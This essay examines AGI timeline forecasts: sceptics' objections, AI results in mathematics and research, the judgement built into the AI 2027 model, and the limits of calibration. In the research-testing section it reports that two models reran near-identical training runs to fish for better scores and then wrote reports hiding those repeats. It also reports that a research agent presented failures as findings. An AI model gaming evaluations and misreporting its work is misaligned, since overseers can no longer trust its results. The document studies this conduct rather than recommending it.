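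Another possible gap is learning after training. A model can use what it reads during a task, but its parameters stay the same, and further training on new material can damage what it learned before. Some StarCraft players think AlphaStar's results stopped improving because its opponents met it repeatedly and found its weaknesses. Bouchard expects AlphaStar to have the advantage over a human in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but expects the human to have the advantage in a best-of-100 match played over a month.

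This objection implies that an AI's advantage over a human colleague should shrink during a long job, as the colleague gets to know the work. METR's tests would largely miss that effect. As titotal points out, METR's human testers are not top experts and don't know the tasks beforehand, so horizons measured against experts on familiar work would be much shorter. Developers can partly compensate by having models keep notes, but nobody knows how much this will help.

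In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter Normal Tech, suspected that language models can't do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data will stop helping once it no longer adds new kinds of task. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Their view implies that models will do well on the kinds of task developers train them for and much worse on others.

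Outsiders find that hard to test because they don't know what the training data contains. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. This could be a sign of generality, or developers could have trained their models on similar games. Unless critics say beforehand how much similarity would disqualify a result, they can explain away almost any success.

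The most common objection in late 2026 concerns vague tasks, such as planning research, where reinforcement learning has no quick check. Lifland and Jurkovic treated this as a separate gap in their 2025 model. They estimated how long AI would take to get from projects with clear instructions and tests to the same projects with only a vague description. Assuming progress continued at its 2024 pace, Jurkovic's median estimate was 3 months, Lifland's was 6 months, and the median for two professional forecasters was 18 months.

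If feedback is essential, scores should keep rising on checkable tasks and stall on the rest. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks, though he concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. The evidence so far fits a lag better than a stall. A lag would delay AGI by a few years but, unlike a stall, would not invalidate the scaling-law argument.

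### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence that high scores can reflect real ability comes from mathematics. Patel's sceptic complained in 2023 that popular benchmarks mostly tested memory. A model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, so research mathematics is a good check on whether years of rising exam scores reflected more than memory.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July the model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that people could verify the counterexample extremely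 quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

These results refute one of Bouchard's arguments. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and compute would change this. A year later, three computer scientists published a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Data and compute had not increased a millionfold in that time. The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion, since the training data can't have contained these proofs, although it did contain much related mathematics.

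Solved mathematics problems are weaker evidence about work outside mathematics, because a proof can be checked. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, and a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the 500 answers at random has only a 1% chance of picking a correct one. The same model would therefore be very useful for mathematics but of little use for strategy, where no such checker exists. Companies also tend to announce the problems their models solved and not those on which they failed, so outsiders can't estimate the success rate.

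In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, had already accepted that language models could prove theorems from given premises. He thinks they lack a way to invent the premises, as Einstein did for general relativity when there were few observations to generalise from. Mathematics barely tests this ability, because an AI that settles an old conjecture works from axioms that people chose and on a question that people asked. Zahavy could therefore accept every proof of 2026 without changing his mind.

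### Research without a quick check

AI research is a harder test, and the results are mixed. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and told them to invent a new post-training method. The benchmark for success was a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. With equal training time it achieved only 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, then wrote reports that hid or played down the repeats. In its working notes, Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

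Vagueness doesn't fully explain this failure, because the models had a numerical score to improve. But the score was noisy and each attempt was expensive, so they couldn't make thousands of attempts and keep the best. A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain it either, because two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training and still fell short of its result. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried the method and gave it up after several bad experiments.

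The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Owen and Bye measured the models against an idea that had already worked, and many ideas that human researchers try fail. They also say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks without a numerical score. They gave the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agent's two papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

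The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But it made poor decisions about what to do next. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It rejected promising ideas on the basis of small tests, then presented the failures as findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

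AI reviewers told the agent about many of the flaws that the human graders later found. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agent responded mainly by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better researchers, and the lack of feedback would matter less. Two bad papers aren't enough to test that ability, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

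The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor also co-wrote the study, which might suggest a bias towards finding failure. However, the team recorded its predictions beforehand, and some were too pessimistic. Nine of eleven respondents wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

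Other tests suggest that the remaining gap may be narrow. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model. None produced a fundamentally new method, but the models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no research judgement, although choosing the next experiment is easier than choosing a question that merits a paper.

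Models with higher scores also help human researchers more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Ordinary work and the economy

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to automate his tasks, and AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on a wider set of tasks. If the two sets are even roughly comparable, this is rapid progress on realistic work. But meeting 65% of the criteria is very different from doing 65% of the job, because a single invented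 figure means an otherwise excellent article is not ready to publish.

AI's effect on GDP and employment so far looks small beside the rise in benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

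Small economic effects are weak evidence that an ability is missing, because slow adoption would also produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that businesses were leaving many existing abilities unused, partly because of cost. Large effects would be much stronger evidence that the ability exists, because customers soon stop paying for work that fails. Bouchard proposes a different economic sign, a collapse in the value of AI companies, but gives no date for it. A collapse could also happen because investors overpaid for a technology that works.

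### Results that would settle the matter

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. To test a model's originality, he has proposed that developers train it only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

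Reports of the test differ. 程 (2026), in the Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives the cut-off as 1901 and the target as Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity. The choice of target matters because Zahavy used general relativity as his example of a discovery that nobody could have reached by generalising from data. A model that rediscovered general relativity without hints would prove him wrong, so with that target a sceptic and a believer agree in advance on what would count as success.

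We would learn much less from a failure. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, and far less text survives from before 1911, so a model trained only on that text might fail because it was weak at everything. To rule this out, the testers could also give it problems that physicists solved soon after 1911 with methods they already had. If it solved those and failed at relativity, general weakness would not explain the failure.

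The testers would also have to keep out later knowledge. Scanned old books can have modern introductions, and a request to "describe gravity as the curvature of space and time" would give away the central idea. The testers would have to fix the number of attempts and say who picks the best answer. The model could do part of the checking itself by using Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference. 金融界's *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论* (2026) reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has already trained a model called GPT-1900 to attempt such rediscoveries.

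But relativity is too hard and too narrow as a test of AGI. Almost no human could pass it, so a system could match most people at all cognitive work and still fail. A system could also pass it yet be unable to learn a new job.

The other objections need their own tests. To measure the speed of learning, researchers could invent a game after a model is trained, give the model and human beginners the same number of practice rounds, and compare their progress. To test learning after training, they could place an AI and a new employee in similar jobs for six months and change the procedures halfway through. If the AI adapted as well as the employee, Bouchard's main argument would fail. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. The results would be more convincing if the graders also received papers by human teams with the same question and budget, without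 being told which papers people wrote.

For a broader test, an outside group could wait until a developer has finished a model, then draw 200 non-physical tasks at random from a list covering every occupation and have experts compare the model's work with that of skilled people. If the model matched them on all 200, it would very likely fall short on fewer than 1.5% of the tasks on the list, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 200 less than 5% of the time. Developers couldn't train for the particular tasks, and critics couldn't pick ones they expected the model to fail. But tasks short enough to grade this way would reveal little about whether the model could learn on the job, so the sample would have to include some that last for months.

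## Where personal judgement enters a forecast

Nobody has yet run most of these tests, so anyone who wants a date for AGI has to fill the gaps with judgement. In a gut-feeling forecast, the forecaster chooses a probability or a date by judgement, without a stated rule for deriving it from data. The forecast may reflect years of reading and argument, but another person can't reproduce it by following the same steps.

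A trend projection involves much less judgement. Anyone who extends METR's original trend to a horizon of 167 hours gets a date in 2030, though someone still has to decide that this is the right trend. A model with judged inputs also follows fixed rules, but people have to estimate some of the inputs, and their estimates differ.

Superforecasters, who have proven records on mostly short-range political and economic questions, usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. They then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case. If something has failed to happen in n years of trying, a simple rule due to the mathematician Laplace gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that it will happen in the next m years. The forecaster has to judge which year to count from, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Counting from 1956, when researchers founded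 AI as a field, gives 70 years without AGI and a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 14 years without AGI and a 40% chance.

### Judgement inside the AI 2027 model

The AI 2027 timelines model uses code and simulations, but in December 2025, eight months after publishing it, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They called this unfortunate but necessary, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

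The forecasters first had to choose a trend. METR's horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and horizons on SWE-bench Verified had doubled every 2.5 months. After weighing these figures, the forecasters settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table shows when an 80% horizon that stood at 15 minutes in March 2025 would reach each forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder if the doubling time stayed constant.

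| Doubling time | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (SWE-bench Verified) | April 2027 | August 2028 |
| 3.5 months (METR, since 2024) | February 2028 | December 2029 |
| 4.5 months (the forecasters' choice) | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | January 2031 | September 2034 |

Three of the four rows use a measured trend, and those rows alone give dates more than seven years apart.

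The shape of the curve matters about as much, since the model's accelerating curve reaches Lifland's threshold three years sooner than its exponential one. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan how he sets the shape. He wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, such as from one minute to five or from 100 years to 500, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He then chose the curve that fitted them best and gave some weight to past data. This is a sensible precaution against working backwards from a preferred date, but the answers are still intuitions, because nobody has seen an AI go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks.

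Lifland also told Filan that people "disagree wildly" about the threshold. The model's second method adds up the time needed to close the gaps between a benchmark and the real job, including gaps that nobody has thought of. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for these unknown gaps, Lifland 5.5, and the professional forecasters about 15.

Finally, the forecasters adjusted the results by hand. Lifland's two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030. After the group rebuilt the model, he moved its median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident.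 These adjustments may well be improvements, but no calculation shows why the right figure is 60% rather than 50% or 65%.

Judgement can also make separate methods agree. In the same update, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date for automated coding. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. But it is a weak reason for confidence, because he chose the inputs to all three based on the same overall picture of AI progress. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

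The year in the title *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo's own forecast, not from the timelines model. Lifland told Filan that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024, before METR had published its time horizons. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on those might be enough. The team built the model late in the project, mainly to explain its reasoning. By then Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story.

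### Whether a model improves on intuition

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends this mixture of judgement and modelling, which the group calls "vibes+modeling". People can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. A law degree, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. A student who enrols and refuses to think about AGI is acting as if it were far away, while one who avoids all such commitments because the future is so uncertain is acting as if AGI might be close. Lifland thinks it is better to make the assumption explicit, and better still to work out its consequences in a model.

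The best argument for this view is that other people can check a model. titotal could expose the bug in the AI 2027 model because the forecasters had published their code. If Lifland had only given 2027 as his intuitive guess, there would have been no bug to find. Forecasters who write down a model also commit themselves to intermediate predictions, such as next year's time horizons, which can turn out wrong long before AGI arrives.

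None of this shows that the final date is more accurate, and in one case intuition seems to have been more accurate than the model. Lifland recalls that the original model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and that his instinct was to move it to 2030. By the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more right. Kokotajlo noticed that December that his intuitions conflicted with the rebuilt model, and he mostly went with the model.

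A model can also make a guess look like a measurement. Bouchard complains that many readers took *AI 2027* for something more scientific than an exercise in judgement, and the late disclaimer suggests that the forecasters had not made clear enough how much they relied on judgement. A reader who sees "November 2029" is likely to assume that the evidence can distinguish that date from 2033. titotal advised against offering an alternative model, since a precise yearly forecast would only create overconfidence, and recommended looking for plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

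The forecasters agree about robust plans but point out that "extreme uncertainty" is ambiguous. It could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 1% chance for the next ten. It could also mean giving some weight to the views of people who run AI companies, which gives a far higher chance. Someone still has to choose between these meanings, and that choice is a judgement about probabilities even if nobody writes it down.

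### Can anyone date an undiscovered idea?

Bouchard's objection is more fundamental than a dispute over inputs. It assumes that AGI needs discoveries nobody has made, such as how an AI could keep learning on the job. If that is true, no chart of present abilities can show when AGI will arrive. To illustrate this, Bouchard asks how good AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, would have to become at Go before anyone would expect it to bake a croissant.

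Kokotajlo rejects at least part of this premise. He considers continual learning and learning from few examples the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he thinks that much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research without these abilities, and that the automated researchers would then soon find whatever was missing. The tests in the previous section are relevant to this disagreement, but nobody has settled it.

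The next premise is that nobody has shown an ability to predict when new basic science will arrive. Bouchard has the stronger case here. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo gave a 30 or 40% chance that current methods would stall within a few years. In that case, he expected the necessary breakthroughs in "maybe 2033, maybe 2035, maybe 2030". Bouchard asks why they should not come in 2070 or 2130.

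Kokotajlo answered that AI has arguably gone through several shifts of this size in a decade, and that the industry now spends enormous sums on removing the obstacles. That gives a rate of shifts, but forecasting a date also requires knowing how many are still to come. At an average of one shift every four years, AGI is four years away if it needs one more and 40 years away if it needs ten. Toby Ord similarly says that each time AI masters a benchmark, there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten more (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

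Bouchard concludes that such forecasts have very little meaning or value and may even be worse than saying nothing. This follows if the forecast gives a narrow range of dates, but less clearly if the range is wide. A forecaster can assign some probability to each possible number of remaining discoveries, and the resulting spread of dates would be somewhat informative because it would show how little anyone knows.

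The usual reply is that a confident "not soon" is also a guess. Bouchard, who put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05% (one in 2,000), agreed that his number was subjective too. But the objection doesn't support a number that small, because someone who can't tell when the missing discoveries will come can't be nearly certain that they won't come by 2035. Someone who made 2,000 independent claims with that much confidence should expect to be wrong at most once, and few people have such a record on any question about new technology. By comparison, Laplace's rule gave 12% even when the count started in 1956.

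The reply implies that 2027 and "not this century" are both judgements that need some reason for trust, so it doesn't justify the early dates.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, agreed on two conditions for accurate expert intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough for the signs an expert notices to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander sees many burning buildings and soon learns whether a floor held, whereas a long-range political forecaster meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel just as confident when both conditions are missing, so an expert's confidence doesn't show that they are met.

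James Shanteau had reached a similar view in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges tended to perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers tended to perform badly. He attributed the difference mainly to their tasks. Experts do better when a task repeats, they get feedback, and they can break the problem into parts.

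Forecasting AI is several tasks, and they differ a great deal on these conditions.

| What the forecaster judges | Is the past a good guide? | When does the answer arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score six months from now | Usually, unless methods change | Within months |
| Growth in time horizons over the next year | Partly, since the pace has changed before | Within a year, with large errors |
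| The time horizon needed to automate coding | No earlier case exists | Once, when it happens |
| The date of a missing discovery | Hardly | Perhaps not for decades |
| The date of AGI | No earlier case exists | Once, and people may dispute it |

The short-range tasks come closest to meeting the conditions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey respondents' predictions for a year of AI progress with what happened. Anyone who takes the survey every year gets the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein had in mind. The AI Futures Project also grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and by mid-2026 estimated that actual progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

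However, skill at these tasks need not carry over to the others. Kokotajlo says he has learned to trust his sense of where AI is heading because it has worked well over the past decade. In that time he could check his judgement on things like how quickly models would improve, but not on which level of ability is enough for AGI, because no AI had reached that level. He uses the grades to predict automated coding in mid-2027, assuming 75% of the scenario's pace, but he still relies on the scenario's original guess about how much progress is needed.

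The same caution applies to superforecasters. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that organisers selected them for skill at forecasting near-term political events, which may not extend to long-range forecasts of a new technology. They may not have an advantage on AI over shorter periods either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

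Forecasters might not get clear feedback on their AGI predictions even after the event. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. A forecaster who had predicted AGI for 2026 could therefore count the prediction as correct even if a critic disagreed.

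By these standards, intuitions about the date of AGI deserve little trust. Neither a sceptic who has watched AI disappoint people for 40 years nor an engineer at an AI company has any experience of AGI's arrival. The standards offer some support for modelling, because a model breaks the problem into parts and forecasters can get feedback on a few of them. But they don't support the parts that nobody has been able to check, which in the AI 2027 model include the threshold and the later shape of the curve.

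### What a bare 65% leaves out

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Few people have thought about the question for longer, but the number alone leaves out most of what he is forecasting.

"Minimal AGI" is a lower milestone than many people would assume. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* says Legg defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for agents that can do things like invent scientific theories or compose symphonies, and he expected it three to six years later. So someone could accept the 65% and still think AI is unlikely to match the best scientists before the 2030s.

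The forecast also doesn't specify who would decide whether AGI had arrived. Legg has proposed that an AI should first pass a broad set of tests, and that teams with full access to the system should then spend months searching for weaknesses. If a company finished such a system in November 2027, the search would end after the deadline, so the forecast might be correct on the last day of 2027 without anyone being able to show it.

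A reader also can't tell from the 65% alone how much Legg changed his mind. In December 2025 he had given 50% by 2028. Suppose both deadlines fall at the end of 2027, and he had thought AGI equally likely to arrive in each month if it hadn't arrived already. His estimate should then have dropped to about 31% after nearly a year without it. To go from 31% to 65%, he would have had to treat the year's developments as about four times as likely if AGI was close as if it wasn't. If "by 2028" included all of 2028, this calculation would change. The 65% also doesn't show which developments persuaded him, so a reader can't judge whether they should have.

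The remaining 35% could be spread in almost any way over later years, or assigned to AGI never arriving. A forecaster who assumes that the chance of arrival stays the same each month, and gives 65% for the first 13 months, would give about 87% by the end of 2028. Another, who believes that current methods will either work very soon or turn out to lack something fundamental, could also give 65% before 2028, but only 67% by the end of 2028 and 75% by 2050. Their advice to someone planning for 2035 would be quite different, even though they would answer Legg's question the same way.

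Legg published a fuller forecast in his 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He named 2025 as the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The mean was later because he gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. He explained his reasoning in an interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Around 2001 he had concluded that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found methods that could use them. He expected that in the 2020s developers would then be able to train models on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. A critic can examine each of these steps, although the last one, from that amount of data to AGI, is again a judgement.

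### Reporting a spread of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that everyone should give a wide range of dates, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume that the others, who may know things they don't, are almost certainly wrong. Second, many experts give wide ranges themselves when asked for more than a single year.

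Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, but his forecast covers a wide range. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 the most likely year for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most people who hear that such an AI is four years away take that to mean something like three to five. Ord thinks a policymaker who saw the whole range would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be closer to what Kokotajlo means.

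Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. He thinks that even an interval this wide doesn't let people pick whichever date suits them. For example, a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore that risk just because experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

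A spread this wide can still guide some decisions. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have influence therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and writing it may still be the best thing its author could do. But the spread is less useful when a decision depends on the exact probability. A student starting a three-year law degree in March 2026 would face a 10% chance of AI overtaking them before they graduate on Ord's figures and about 28% on Kokotajlo's, although the two forecasts use different milestones. Even though both spreads are broad, the student might reasonably enrol if they accepted Ord's forecast but not if they accepted Kokotajlo's.

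Governments have a similar problem. A spread from 3 to 100 years is a reason to prepare for both early and late arrival, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget between the two. Ord recommends a mixture of projects, with some people preparing for early arrival and others building institutions that take decades to establish. How much to spend on each depends on the probability of arrival in the next few years, which is what forecasters disagree about most.

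A wide spread also makes a forecast harder to test. Transformative AI could arrive in any year from 2030 to 2125 and still fall inside Ord's interval.

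## Why a forecast of AGI's date can hardly be calibrated

Calibration is the match, across a set of forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 100 different days, it should rain on about 70 of them. The outcome of a single forecast can't show whether the person who made it is well calibrated, so someone who gives one spread of dates for AGI is much harder to check than a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions.

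### Calibration, resolution and accuracy

A perfectly calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. If it rains on 50 days out of 100, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is also possible to have perfect resolution and very poor calibration, for example by saying 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry day.

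Accuracy is how close the probabilities came to what happened, and it depends on both calibration and resolution. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy with two common scores, and lower is better on both.

- The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
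- The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. This is also how researchers calculate a language model's loss on a single token.

A forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are 0.11 and 2.30. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes p but states f expects a Brier score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p.

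The average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and is 0.25 when it rains on half the days. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency of rain in each group of days and the overall frequency. In the table, one forecaster says 50% every day. The other three sort the days into the same two groups of 50, with rain on 45 days in one group and 5 in the other, but state different probabilities.

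| Stated chance of rain | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.098 | 0.47 |

The overconfident forecaster, who says 99% or 1%, does better on the Brier score than the timid one, who says 70% or 30%, but worse on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme mistakes much more, and the penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes, so that forecasters have a strong reason not to dismiss a small risk.

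### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose someone's "90%" claims really come true only 70% of the time. How many would we have to check to notice? A usual standard is a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time and catches the overconfident one 80% of the time. The standard approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 19.3

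so the test needs about 20 resolved forecasts. With 20, the rule would be to reject the forecaster's claim to calibration if five or more fail. A calibrated forecaster would have that many failures 4% of the time, and the overconfident one 76% of the time. An exact calculation shows that 25 forecasts are needed to reach the full 80%.

Twenty forecasts are enough only because the error is so large. If the claims came true 85% of the time, the test would need about 250 forecasts. The forecasts must also be independent. The test covers only claims made at 90%, so a forecaster's 10% and 50% claims would need their own tests.

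### One arrival

AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Sarma and colleagues give this as their first reason why nobody can assess whether AGI forecasts are calibrated.

Suppose a believer gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and a sceptic gives 10%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the result favours the sceptic by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome 90% and the believer gave it 50%. If AGI does arrive, the result favours the believer by 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally at first should then place 64% of their trust in the sceptic in the first case and 83% in the believer in the second.

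Neither result would show that either of them was badly calibrated. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and a forecast of 50% gets the same Brier score, 0.25, whatever happens. The result would be evidence about which of the two to prefer, but only weak evidence if AGI fails to arrive. A sceptic who is right can therefore expect only a modest gain in credibility by 2030.

The imbalance is even greater for a real pair of forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the median forecast was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among five AI experts. The result will favour the experts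 by 9 to 1 if Bostrom affirms it by then, but will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

Tetlock and colleagues met the same problem with nuclear war. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, they would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. The absence of nuclear war also doesn't show that the risk was small. If the true risk had been 5% every year from 1997 to 2022, there would still have been a 28% chance of none.

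### Many deadlines, one date

Forecasters usually give probabilities for several deadlines, but the date AGI arrives decides all of these forecasts, so they test calibration little better than one forecast would. Suppose someone gives at least a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, by the end of 2036 and so on up to 2054. Those 20 forecasts would be enough for the test above if their outcomes were independent. But if AGI arrives in 2034, all 20 come true, and if it arrives in 2060, all 20 fail. Asking 1,000 people doesn't solve this, because the same date decides all their forecasts.

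A better record would come from asking the forecaster each January for the probability that AGI arrives in the next 12 months. Each year without AGI would then add a little evidence. Ten years without AGI have a 35% probability if the chance is 10% a year and a 90% probability if it is 1% a year, which is only 2.6 times as high. Rejecting the 10% figure at the usual 5% significance level would take 29 years without AGI.

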